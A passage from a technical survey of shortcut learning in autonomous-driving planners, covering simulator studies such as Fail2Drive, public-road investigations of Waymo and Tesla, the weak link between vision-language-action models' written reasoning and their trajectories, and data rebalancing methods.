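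If the next point lies beyond a bend, a planner following the same rule cuts the corner. Jaeger and colleagues show TransFuser and another planner, TCP, doing this at night in a town they hadn't trained on, and driving into the opposing lane. TransFuser also outputs an overhead map of the road, which was fairly accurate in this scene, so the network had detected the bend even though its planned path didn't follow it.

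The suspected cause was a step that averages the image features over the whole scene before planning, which discards much of the information about where things are. The new decoder in the table keeps that information. It halved collisions with static objects, which in CARLA stand only outside the lanes, and adding shifted views then cut these collisions by another factor of five. These views supply examples of a vehicle that has left its lane, which the expert's driving rarely provides.

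### What changed after the first repair

The new decoder didn't remove the shortcut. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) started from TransFuser++, which already used this decoder, and found two failures even in clear weather and light traffic. When the target point was far away or oddly placed, such as behind the vehicle in a roundabout, the planner failed to produce a coherent path. When the point lay in the next lane, the planner steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic and obstacles in between.

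They give two reasons why the planner heads straight for the target point. A single point gives little information about a manoeuvre such as a lane change, so driving straight at it is a convenient rule. The network also received the point's coordinates very late, in a small final stage with 64 units, where they could easily outweigh what the larger network had extracted from the images. Nguyen and colleagues removed that stage and fed in the target point earlier, alongside the features of the scene. They then supplied the previous, current and next target points.

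They had also changed the expert before changing the network. PDM-Lite, the original expert, has access to the position of every road user, including those the planner's sensors can't detect. If it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the recording pairs "brake" with an image that shows no reason to brake, and the network can fit that frame only by using something else in the scene. The revised expert ignores road users and traffic lights that the planner couldn't detect. It also brakes for nearby hazards without relying on their exact speed.

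| Cumulative change | Driving score, Longest6 v2 | Driving score, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ with the old expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Revised expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Late stage removed | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres each. The largest gain on this benchmark came from changing the expert while keeping the network and the amount of data the same. The gain from using three target points is smaller than the variation between training runs on Longest6 v2, but not on Bench2Drive.

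These changes made most kinds of infraction rarer, but the planner left its route more often. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it no longer snaps back to the target points after drifting off. The recordings show only vehicles that are on their route, so they contain no examples of vehicles returning to it. The shortcut had compensated for this gap until the changes weakened it.

With more data and sensors, the best version gets a driving score of 95.2 on Bench2Drive, close to the revised expert's 96.8. It completes 86.8% of the routes without an infraction, compared with the expert's 96.6%. The driving score partly understates the remaining difference because an infraction near the end of a short route lowers it only slightly.

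### Edited scenes for a planner with perfect perception

It is often hard to tell whether a camera-based planner's failure began in perception or in planning. This is less of a problem with PlanT 2.0, the privileged planner from the construction-site example. It is also a strong planner, successfully completing 83.8% of routes on Bench2Drive, compared with 92.3% for its expert, PDM-Lite. Gerstenecker and colleagues also moved and turned the vehicle itself in recorded scenes.

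Besides swerving for roadworks in another lane, the planner used the vehicle's heading as a sign that the road was clear. In four scenes, an obstacle blocked the lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pull out. The planner waited when the vehicle pointed straight ahead. As Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the vehicle, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed at about 10 to 15 degrees, although the oncoming cars were still there.

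PDM-Lite starts to turn into the other lane only when the road is free, and the dataset contains only successful drives. Driving on was therefore correct in every recorded frame where the vehicle was angled towards the other lane. Like the brake light on the dashboard, the heading reflects a decision the expert has already made. When the planner is driving, a small steering error or an early start could turn the vehicle far enough to trigger the learned rule that an angled vehicle should drive on. Training on shifted and rotated examples weakened this effect but did not remove it.

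Another failure involves a parked car that pulls out in front of the vehicle. The planner outputs positions up to two seconds ahead, so the recorded path it trains on already slows down before the parked car moves. CARLA arranges the parked cars distinctively in this scenario, and the planner learned to brake when it met that arrangement. But when the parked car pulls out depends partly on the approaching vehicle's speed, so braking early delays it, and the vehicle creeps closer to a car that still hasn't moved.

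Gerstenecker and colleagues reproduced this by moving the vehicle forward in one scene. The planned speed correctly fell as the distance to the car ahead shrank to about 6 metres. At shorter distances, the planner set a speed of 36 km/h and drove towards the car as it pulled out. PDM-Lite had never been that close before the car moved, so the recordings contained no example of what to do.

The planner also inferred the vehicle's speed from the speed limit. Its inputs did not include the actual speed, because adding it had made the planner drive worse in early experiments. With a pedestrian crossing ahead, raising the limit from 50 to 120 km/h moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian, as though the vehicle were going faster and needed more room to stop. A slow-moving vehicle might then brake less, or accelerate, to match the longer stopping distance.

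Some failures involve no misleading cue. PDM-Lite passes obstacles with very little clearance, so a planner that makes a small error in copying its path can scrape them, usually by returning to its lane too soon. Because the dataset contains no collisions, the planner often keeps accelerating after one.

### Rare examples and missing ones

Most of these failures come from examples that the recordings lack altogether, rather than from scenario imbalance.

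| Failure | Cue | What the recordings lack |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle doesn't restart | its own low speed | restarts are rare; long waits at a green light are nearly absent |
| Vehicle leaves the road or lane to reach a target point | position of the point | vehicles off their route |
| Swerve for roadworks in another lane | traffic cones | roadworks that require no swerve |
| Pulling out into oncoming traffic | its own heading | a vehicle angled outwards while the other lane is busy |
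| Acceleration towards a car pulling out | arrangement of parked cars, then distance | a car that pulls out late |

Only the inertia problem fits the usual explanation that the training data contain too much routine driving, and it fits only partly. The target-point shortcut is a mixed case because the recordings include some counterexamples, in which the target point lies beyond a bend, but the averaging step probably made them hard to use.

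Codevilla and colleagues also found that their planner reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the training data, which suggests that a simple lack of training examples was part of the problem.

Most entries in the table involve missing examples, partly because of the choice of expert. Unlike PDM-Lite, human drivers start to overtake and then change their minds, stop at odd angles and leave varying gaps, so recordings of them should contain more counterexamples. Those recordings are also far less balanced than the PlanT 2.0 dataset, so imbalance may matter more for planners trained on human driving than these simulator studies suggest.

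The edited scenes show only what the planner would do at one moment, and several of them come from just a handful of examples. A planner that detects objects with cameras might also respond to other cues.

### How far scores fall when familiar scenes change

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested the same idea with complete drives. Their benchmark has 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Within a pair, the road, the starting positions and the traffic stay the same. One route uses a standard scenario, or none, and the other introduces a change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle, a missing cone or an animal in place of a pedestrian. Planners may not train on the altered scenarios. The paper reports the change relative to the original score, which *BLUE* (2026), a later paper on a driving model, writes as

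100 × (altered − familiar) / familiar

| Planner | Success, familiar (%) | Success, altered (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8% |

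The success rates of the seven learned planners fell by 22.8% on average, or about 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 dropped from first to second among them, behind TransFuser++, despite having perfect information about other road users. The expert's success rate fell only slightly, which shows that the altered routes are solvable, though its designers had extended its rules to cover them.

Some experiments test for a shortcut directly. At construction sites, PlanT 2.0's combined score, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed and the large warning sign was left in place. This failure matched the prediction from the edited scenes. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead and fell from 33 to 0 without it, while SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. All three planners had learned from versions of PDM-Lite, but they depended on different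 cues.

PlanT 2.0 also swerved for roadworks in an adjacent lane when it controlled the vehicle, and even for a single mailbox on the centre line. In another pair, an ordinary car ignored the right of way at a junction instead of the usual emergency vehicle. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo then collided more often, probably because only emergency vehicles ignored the right of way in their training data.

The losses varied greatly with what the change demanded. For the four strongest planners (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0), the combined score fell by an average of:

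- 54% when the scene called for an unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road
- 34% when the planner had to steer around an obstacle that looked or stood differently
- 7% when it had to slow or stop for something unfamiliar, such as an animal
- about 4% when the right response was to ignore the change

The small loss in braking tests is evidence that these planners do more than recognise fixed templates. Stickers, snow and other markings on stop signs did not affect three of the four planners. The fourth, SimLingo, went from stop-sign infractions in 6% of drives to 33%, but it still recognised the signs and stopped too far from the line. The low loss in the last group is less informative, because a planner can pass by overlooking a harmless object rather than recognising that it is harmless.

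The largest losses don't clearly show shortcut learning, although Gerstenecker and colleagues present the results as evidence that it is widespread. Every obstacle in training left room to pass, so a planner may fail to wait at a blocked road because it never saw an expert do so, even if it doesn't rely on a misleading cue. The cases with removed cones or displaced roadworks are stronger evidence, because the correct manoeuvre was familiar and only the cue changed. But they rest on few drives, since the 100 pairs are spread over 17 scenario types, or about six pairs per type.

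### Failures on public roads

All the evidence so far comes from simulators. Official US investigations of Waymo and Tesla vehicles describe failures that might look similar, but the published accounts don't trace any of them to a learned shortcut.

Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Austin's school district had recorded about two dozen cases by January 2026, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). Waymo had installed a software update by 17 November 2025 and later recalled the software. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four violations after the update. Waymo also reviewed the buses' light patterns with the district, which suggests that recognising the signals was one concern.

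The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published preliminary findings on one of the later cases. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the vehicle stopped for the school bus on 12 January and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove on. The immediate cause was a human mistake, though someone who saw only a video of the street might have blamed a planner that ignores stop arms.

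In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened a further review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software update, and the agency still wants to establish what caused them, according to a small news site's reading of the filing (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). This doesn't prove that the update had no effect, because the period after it was much longer than the part of the school year before it.

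The Tesla investigation covers nine crashes involving the company's driver-assistance software in fog, glare and similar conditions. According to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), the suspected defect is that cameras missed hazards and warnings came too late for the driver. This suggests a perception failure rather than a planner that had the right information but used the wrong cue.

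Vehicles can appear to have the inertia problem when they have stopped for another reason. In December 2025, Waymo taxis stopped and blocked traffic in San Francisco during a power failure. Lung and Carlson connect the stoppage with the dark traffic lights. A vehicle might stop at a dark junction because of a hand-written rule, a learned planner's uncertainty or a wait for remote help, and a bystander could not tell these causes apart.

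A record of what the vehicle did is not enough to show that its planner used a shortcut. In simulators, researchers ran the same network on two versions of a scene that differed in a single cue, and could check whether the cue and the right action ever occurred separately in the training data. For the school buses, an investigator would need the recorded sensor data, the exact software version and a way to remove the stop arm or the surrounding traffic from the scene. The investigator would also need to know whether a learned planner made the decision. Tampuu and colleagues warn that even with full access, a network that goes straight from sensors to controls has few intermediate results that could show where an error began.

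Public files contain little of this. A file that NHTSA (2026) opened in October on Tesla taxis speeding in school zones lists the alleged behaviour, an estimated 1,000 vehicles and four reports, three of them from social media. Nearly all of the 55 documents then on the agency's page for the Tesla visibility case were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The developers have the networks and recordings needed for such tests, so the lack of a published case is weak evidence of how often shortcuts cause failures on the road.

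## Do driving models that reason in language take the same shortcuts?

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) receive the vehicle's past motion, and their best-documented failure so far looks much like the copycat behaviour of older planners. Developers had hoped that VLAs would cope better with rare situations because they learn from much more than driving recordings. Many VLAs also write a short explanation before they output a trajectory, for example that the vehicle should stop for a pedestrian on the crossing, which seems to give investigators more to examine.

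### From images and text to a trajectory

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general design as

a = H(F(x))

The input x includes camera images, written instructions and the ego status. F is a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text. The action head H turns the output of F into a driving action a. Some action heads write the trajectory as text. Others calculate its coordinates directly, choose it from a list of candidates, or refine random noise into a path.

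The planner in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) first converts images from several cameras and moments into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and adds the vehicle's recent motion and any written instructions. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason uses this input to write a reasoning trace, typically one sentence that gives a decision and its cause. A separate generator then turns random noise into a trajectory made of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. The generator has access to the images, the past motion and the trace, so the trajectory can follow the trace, but it can also follow the past motion directly.

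Broad pretraining was meant to make up for the shortage of rare examples. A driving dataset may contain no overturned lorry, but a network trained on general images and text has probably learned what one looks like. Cosmos-Reason was trained on 3.7 million question-and-answer examples about the physical world, including 24,700 about driving videos. NVIDIA also expected the written reasoning to help by tying each decision to something visible in the scene. The company reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a baseline that outputs only trajectories, and a 35% lower rate of leaving the road in closed-loop simulation.

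Pretraining may help less with missing counterexamples. It can teach a network to recognise an obstacle, but the network still has to learn how hard to brake for it, largely from driving data. If past motion predicts the human driver's speed well in nearly all the recordings, learning to brake for obstacles reduces the imitation error only slightly.

### Available information without authority

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, call information available if a separate program can recover it from the network's visual features. Information has authority over the action if changing it, while everything else stays the same, changes the plan. A passenger who sees an obstacle has the information, but only the driver has authority over the brakes. For an obstacle, the researchers define authority as

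Δ = D(q(obstacle, e), q(no obstacle, e))

where e is the vehicle's past motion, q is the distribution of trajectories that the planner outputs, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. In practice, they used simpler measures, such as the change in planned distance.

They tested Alpamayo-1.5, which has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1, without retraining it. Using CARLA and the Fail2Drive benchmark, they built pairs of scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the vehicle's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. The planner produced six trajectories for each scene. At the first six sites, 58.1% of the trajectories entered the obstacle's footprint, the patch of road it covers. At six new sites, 65.0% did.

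The obstacle was nevertheless easy to detect from the visual features. A linear decoder, which only adds up the features with fixed weights, separated scenes with and without an obstacle at an AUC of 0.998. (AUC is the chance that the decoder scores a random obstacle scene higher than a random empty one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Yet the planner drove into the obstacle's footprint in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away. In most trajectories at 8 metres, the car braked almost to a standstill, but too late.

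A planner might still correct such a plan as it gets closer, so the researchers also let Alpamayo-1.5 drive in AlpaSim, a simulator that can replay reconstructed real scenes. They placed a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes. Front collisions rose from about a quarter to about four fifths of drives, although braking at 1.4 metres per second squared or less would have stopped the car in time.

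In a stricter test, they took a car that was driving ahead in the recording and made it stop. The planner had to brake to avoid it in 24 of the 38 scenes. In those 24, it drove about 2 metres per second slower than when the other car kept moving, but it still hit the stopped car 13 times. The planner therefore responded to the obstacle, but not strongly enough.

### What sets the planned speed

Cercola and colleagues altered the inputs one at a time in 120 recorded clips and measured how far the plan shifted along the direction of travel. Removing the past motion shifted it roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the reasoning trace for another had the smallest effect. In another 120 clips that NVIDIA had labelled as unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, removing the past motion shifted the plan about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras.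 The cameras had relatively more influence on sideways movement.

The factor of ten is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, because some of the shift would occur in any planner, as with VAD's false speed readings. Blank cameras also make little difference to the planned distance in clips where the right action is to keep driving. The pairs of obstacle scenes are better evidence because the past motion stays the same and only the obstacle changes.

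To test the reasoning trace, the researchers also turned a vehicle stopped 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. This is only weak evidence that the trace hardly affects braking, because most trajectories at 8 metres already braked almost to a standstill and had little distance left to cut. A car standing across the lane also takes up less of the lane's length, which may leave the planner more room to stop. Cercola and colleagues treat the result only as supporting evidence, because turning the vehicle changes the images as well as the trace.

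### Adding a braking term during generation

If the planner has the information but doesn't brake enough, perhaps the trajectory generator can't produce a hard stop. To check, the researchers left the network's weights alone and added a correction to each step in which the generator turns noise into a trajectory:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt·v(xₖ) − ηₖ∇E(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the unfinished trajectory after k steps, v is the change that the network computes, and Δt is the step size. E is a penalty that grows as the trajectory runs past a safe stopping point, and ηₖ sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting the gradient ∇E moves the trajectory back towards that point. The method finds the safe stopping point by taking the distance to the obstacle and subtracting half the obstacle's length, the length of the front part of the vehicle and a fixed buffer, so it needs to know the obstacle's distance and length.

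At first, the simulator supplied the exact distance and length. The researchers then used the model's visual features to estimate the distance, and assumed a fixed length. They tried one decoder that summarises the features of the whole image and an attention-based one that preserves information about where things are.

| Source of the obstacle's position | Paths into the footprint, first sites (%) | Paths into the footprint, new sites (%) |
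|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.1 | 65.0 |
| Exact values from the simulator | 14.5 | 6.0 |
| Features summarised over the image | 13.4 | 28.6 |
| Features with their positions | 16.3 | 11.7 |

With exact values, all the remaining failures at the first sites occurred at 8 metres, where the larger obstacles left no room to stop. About a quarter of the original 58.1% may therefore have been unavoidable. The summarised features did slightly better at those sites, but they also made the planner stop short on empty roads, cutting its planned distance by 4.63 metres.

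In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, correction with exact values cut collisions from 13 to none. The vehicle stopped about 18 metres short of the car, which is safe but far from how a person would drive. The correction was also always on, so the test didn't require the system to recognise when to stop.

Cercola and colleagues conclude that the generator can brake and lacks only the connection to the obstacle. But the correction pushes the trajectory to a stop, so part of that ability comes from outside the network. The planner's own late braking is perhaps better evidence that it can stop.

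Automatic use is not yet practical. The decoders trained on CARLA images failed on AlpaSim's more realistic ones. After retraining, they could tell a vehicle from an empty road but had more trouble telling a stopped vehicle from one driving ahead. The AUC of 0.998 therefore shows only that the features encode whether an object is present. A planner also has to recognise that the object is blocking the road and won't move, which the CARLA pairs don't test separately.

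### Why recordings hide the fault

Human drivers rarely approach a stationary object in their lane at speed, because they see it early and slow down or steer around it. Cercola and colleagues applied a strict filter to nuScenes and found only a handful of frames in which a moving vehicle still had to brake for such an object. In a recording, the obstacle, the road layout and the driver's speed also change together, so a planner can perform adequately by continuing the driver's slowdown.

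This difficulty arises in a test on 273 moments from real recordings, each with a stationary object 8 to 45 metres ahead. Only 2.5% of the planned trajectories entered the object's footprint. (The paper also reports that all six trajectories did so in 21.5% of real scenes, so the two figures can't come from the same scenes and inputs.) The planned distance correlated with the vehicle's speed at 0.65 but not with the distance to the object. The paper presents this as a sign of the fault, but most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb and none required braking, so a good planner's distance would also follow its speed.

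If the training data have the same gap, Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on few examples in which keeping the current speed would lead to a collision. That would fit this failure well, but Cercola and colleagues didn't examine the training data or retrain the model with such examples.

### Taking the camera away from Impromptu-VLA

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested another planner, Impromptu-VLA, with altered images. The planner receives one front camera image and a text listing the vehicle's current state and its motion over the last three seconds. The tests were open loop on nuScenes and closed loop on NeuroNCAP, a simulator for dangerous situations such as a stationary vehicle in the lane, where a higher score means safer driving.

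| Image input | L2 error on nuScenes (m) | NeuroNCAP score | NeuroNCAP collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6 |
| Random noise | 0.323 | 1.471 | 73.7 |
| None | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3 |
| Resolution cut by 90% | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0 |

Removing the image raised the L2 error by 7.1%, a smaller relative increase than when Li and colleagues blanked VAD's images, and lowered the NeuroNCAP score by 14.6%. From this, He and colleagues conclude that closed-loop driving depends more on vision than open-loop prediction does. But the two percentages describe different quantities, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. The collision rate, also a closed-loop measure, rose by only 2.7 percentage points, or 3.5% in relative terms.

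The most worrying result is that Impromptu-VLA crashed in about three quarters of the tests even with normal images, which leaves little room for the collision rate to rise when the images are removed. The scores also don't fall steadily as the image loses information. A heavily blurred image gave a lower score than no image at all, and shuffling large blocks of the visual tokens raised the score to 1.680. Poor images may mislead the planner or just make it drive more cautiously. In one example with a stationary car, the planner slowed when it had the image and drove on without it, so vision does have some influence on its driving.

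### Does the explanation shape the plan?

To test a written reason directly, a researcher has to change it while the images stay the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with Alpamayo-1.5, Alpamayo-R1, AutoVLA and Orion. One edit changed a decision to move left around a truck on the right into a decision to move right around a truck on the left. Because any change of wording might disturb a network, they also paraphrased each trace without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

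effect of meaning = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

Changing the meaning of the text moved the trajectories much less than blanking the cameras did. Orion's design may partly explain its result, since its trajectory generator receives an internal planning signal rather than the written text.

Other work suggests that the trace has more influence on the trajectory. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports that editing the trace changes the trajectory in Alpamayo planners, and that adjusting how strongly the trace influences the trajectory improves driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj in which Alpamayo-R1's trajectories deviated 5.3 times more when disturbed sensor inputs also changed the trace. But a disturbance strong enough to change the trace probably also changes the visual features that the trajectory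 generator uses, so the experiment doesn't show that the change in the trace caused the larger deviation.

A trace's weak influence on the plan isn't always bad for safety. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* also cites a finding that fewer than half of one driving VLA's traces match the scene, so a planner that followed every such trace would often act on a false description. But weak influence is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the trace to explain a crash, because the trace may give a sensible explanation for a plan that had another cause.

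Training a model for driving may also weaken some of the general ability that made pretraining attractive. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which parts of a scene affected the vehicle and what would happen if those parts changed. Guessing would score 45.8%. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model, scored 70.6%, while Alpamayo-1.5, the driving model the paper pairs with it, scored 36.9%. A score below chance suggests a problem with the form of the answers as well as their content, and the benchmark did mark answers wrong when its program couldn't read them. Across the models, the correlation between correct answers and trajectory error was −0.1, but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

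### Learning to stop more often

Some developers train driving models on counterfactual reasoning, such as explaining that a crash would not have happened if the car ahead had kept moving. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) examined what this changes by training two versions of each of five vision-language models on accident videos. One version wrote a counterfactual explanation before choosing to stop, slow down or keep its speed, and the other chose without writing one.

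The explanations mostly made the models more cautious. With explanations, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% when the right answer was to stop, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% when it was to keep going. On ordinary videos without an accident, it chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases, compared with 25% for the version without explanations.

Oh and Lee then removed objects from the videos to see whether this caution depended on the actual danger. People changed their decisions most often when the cause of the accident disappeared. The Qwen model with explanations changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause disappeared, 55% when an irrelevant object did, and 52% when a patch of background did. The model's attention to the objects that caused accidents was also about the same with and without explanations.

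Oh and Lee call this a linguistic shortcut, in which training on explanations shifts the model's decisions without tying them to the scene. The exact cue remains unclear. When text was added to harmless videos, the model trained on explanations braked in 72% of cases if the text described a hazard and 79% if it was neutral. If alarming words were the cue, the hazard text should have caused more braking. The model seems to have learned a general tendency to brake, which unrelated text can strengthen.

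The explanations also affected trajectories on ordinary roads. On the nuScenes validation samples, training with counterfactual data reduced the share of plans that moved at least half a metre sideways from 6.6% to 1.9%. In the 1,676 samples where the human driver moved that far, the share fell from 18.9% to 5.6%. Oh and Lee suggest that, on a dataset with so much straight driving, this reduction in sideways movement may explain some of the gains that others have reported for counterfactual training. The results are consistent with their suggestion but don't prove it.

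### From a few models to the whole class

Only Alpamayo-1.5 has gone through the full set of tests for availability and authority. Cercola and colleagues made smaller checks on two other models. Senna outputs driving decisions in words. Its decision was to slow or stop in 12% of scenes both with and without a stopped vehicle ahead, even though it often mentioned the vehicle. Changing the input speed, however, changed how often it braked. VaVAM, which uses video but no language and has no explicit speed input, entered obstacle footprints less often than Alpamayo-1.5 but collided just as often in closed loop. The three models differ in too many ways for these checks to establish a common cause.

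The other studies cover a limited range of models. Two of the four models that Manalu and colleagues tested share an architecture, He and colleagues tested only one model, and Oh and Lee used general models of 1 to 7 billion parameters that they trained themselves. In the complete drives of Fail2Drive, one VLA, SimLingo, lost more performance than the average planner, while another, Orion, lost less.

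One well-tested model is enough to refute the idea that pretraining and written reasoning reliably prevent a planner from relying on its own past motion. It can't show how common the fault is among VLAs, or whether they have it less often than planners without language. To answer that, researchers would have to test versions of one planner, with and without the pretraining and the reasoning, on the same pairs of obstacle scenes. NVIDIA's comparison with a trajectory-only baseline comes closest, but it reports gains in overall planning accuracy and safety, which don't show whether the planner brakes because of the obstacle or because the vehicle was already slowing down.

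## Does rebalancing the training data help?

Rebalancing changes how often a network trains on the examples it already has, and it is a much older way to address the shortage of rare driving examples than broad pretraining. ALVINN, a small early network that steered a test vehicle, learned while a person drove. On a long straight road, almost every new image was paired with straight steering, and training only on those images would have erased what the network had learned about turning. Dean Pomerleau therefore kept older images in a buffer and controlled which ones were replaced by new images, so that turns stayed in the training set.

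In 2016, Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a larger network to steer from camera images. They increased the share of curves in the training data to counter a bias towards driving straight. Both projects also used images altered to look as if the vehicle had drifted off course, which resampling could not have supplied.

### Sorting by scenario or by path

The usual procedure today is to sort the recordings into groups and draw more often from the small ones. In the FlowDrive paper, Wang and colleagues compare two groupings of nuPlan data: by scenario type, and by the shape of the path that the expert drove next. Both use the same formula for the weight of a sample in group s:

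wₛ = 1 / (fₛ + ε)

Here fₛ is the group's share of all samples, and ε is a small constant that keeps the weight finite. The training program scales the weights to an average of 1 and draws samples in proportion to them. If ε is negligible, every group supplies the same number of draws. The table shows scores out of 100 in a closed-loop nuPlan test with reactive traffic.

| How the program draws training samples | Score |
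|---|---|
| As they come | 81.91 |
| Balanced by scenario type | 80.08 |
| Balanced by path shape, 20 clusters | 85.37 |

Balancing by scenario type made the planner slightly worse. Wang and colleagues counted the paths it selected and found only slightly fewer stationary ones and more of some other shapes that were already common. Repeating samples may also have done harm. If ε is negligible and a million samples cover all 73 of nuPlan's scenario types, each type supplies about 13,700 of every million draws. If a type has only one sample, the network trains on it about 13,700 times in one pass through the data.

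The paper gives one score per method and doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the loss of 1.8 points could be due to chance. The gain from path clusters is less likely to be chance because it recurs. The planner scored 83.45 with 5 clusters, 85.08 with 10 and 85.38 with 30. Path clusters also raised the score of another network, Diffusion Planner, from 82.38 to 84.86.

About half of FlowDrive's gain comes from three scenario types that involve turning. Its score rose from 67.8 to 76.3 at the start of left turns, from 76.5 to 81.4 at the start of right turns, and from 80.7 to 87.2 in scenarios with high sideways acceleration. Its score on lane changes, which rebalancing should help, fell from 87.2 to 86.1. Its score on following another vehicle in lane fell by five points, though the test has only 15 such scenarios.

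This test has at most 100 scenarios of each type, so turns count for much more than they would in a random sample of driving. On ordinary recordings, the same planner might score no better, or even worse, as in the earlier calculation with one weight for ego status and vision.

Across three nuPlan test sets, balancing by path shape added 3.5 to 3.8 points when the other traffic reacted to the planner, but less than one point when the traffic repeated its recorded movements. The largest relative gain was on interPlan, which alters nuPlan scenes so that the planner must do more than follow its lane, such as steer around a parked vehicle. FlowDrive's score there rose from 31.4 to 37.0, still below the 41.2 of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. The paper's average improvement of 4.94% is relative to the original scores, and interPlan accounts for about half of it.

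### A planner that gained little from balancing

Phan-Minh and colleagues had tried something similar on their Las Vegas recordings, with much less effect. Their planner, DriveIRL, generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the route and uses a network to choose among them. To balance the training set, they duplicated scenarios with turns, with a vehicle close ahead, or with a stopped vehicle coming up. This changed the mix only mildly, reducing straight driving from 89.6% of scenarios to 82.2%. Right turns still made up only 2.7% and left turns 3.5%.

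Another remedy tested, focal loss, multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − P)², where P is the probability that the network gives to the trajectory closest to the expert's. An example keeps 1% of its loss when P is 90% and 64% when P is 20%. This gives more influence to examples the network still predicts poorly, without needing scenario labels.

| Loss | Training set | Safety score | Path error | Collisions (%) | Driving too close (%) |
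|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal | original | 0.925 | 2.29 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Focal | balanced | 0.913 | 2.21 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary | original | 0.910 | 2.39 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary | balanced | 0.922 | 2.28 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Balancing the data improved all four measures with the ordinary loss. With focal loss, it lowered the path error slightly but made the three safety measures worse. The collision rates represent one, five, four and two collisions in 1,000 simulated scenarios, so any ranking based on them is weak.

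The errors in turns are more informative. With the ordinary loss, balancing reduced the path error in right turns from 5.76 to 5.16 but barely changed the error in left turns, which was 5.07 after balancing. Focal loss on the original data reduced the errors further, to 4.50 in right turns and 4.24 in left turns. Phan-Minh and colleagues conclude that balancing and focal loss have much the same effect, but that focal loss works better.

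This result is consistent with FlowDrive's. DriveIRL's hand-written generator supplies paths that follow the bends of the route, and the researchers had removed lane changes from the data, so the network mainly has to choose a speed. FlowDrive's network has to produce the whole path, so an imbalance in path shapes can harm it more.

### Giving more weight to moments of change

The moments at which copying fails can occur in any scenario type, so a method aimed at copying has to find them directly. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, do this by training a copycat on purpose. A small network ψ receives only the expert's past actions and predicts the next one. Its squared error at moment t is

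APEₜ = (ψ(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)²

The copycat's error is large at keyframes, the moments when a waiting car pulls away or a moving one starts to brake for a light. The researchers then train the real planner on images, giving more weight to frames where this error is large. In the simplest version, frames above a chosen error threshold get a fixed high weight and all others get 1. The extra step took less than 15 minutes on their largest dataset.

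Their reasoning, which generalises the 600-frame example, is that training favours copying if the share of frames where the action changes is smaller than the training error of the policy that drives best.

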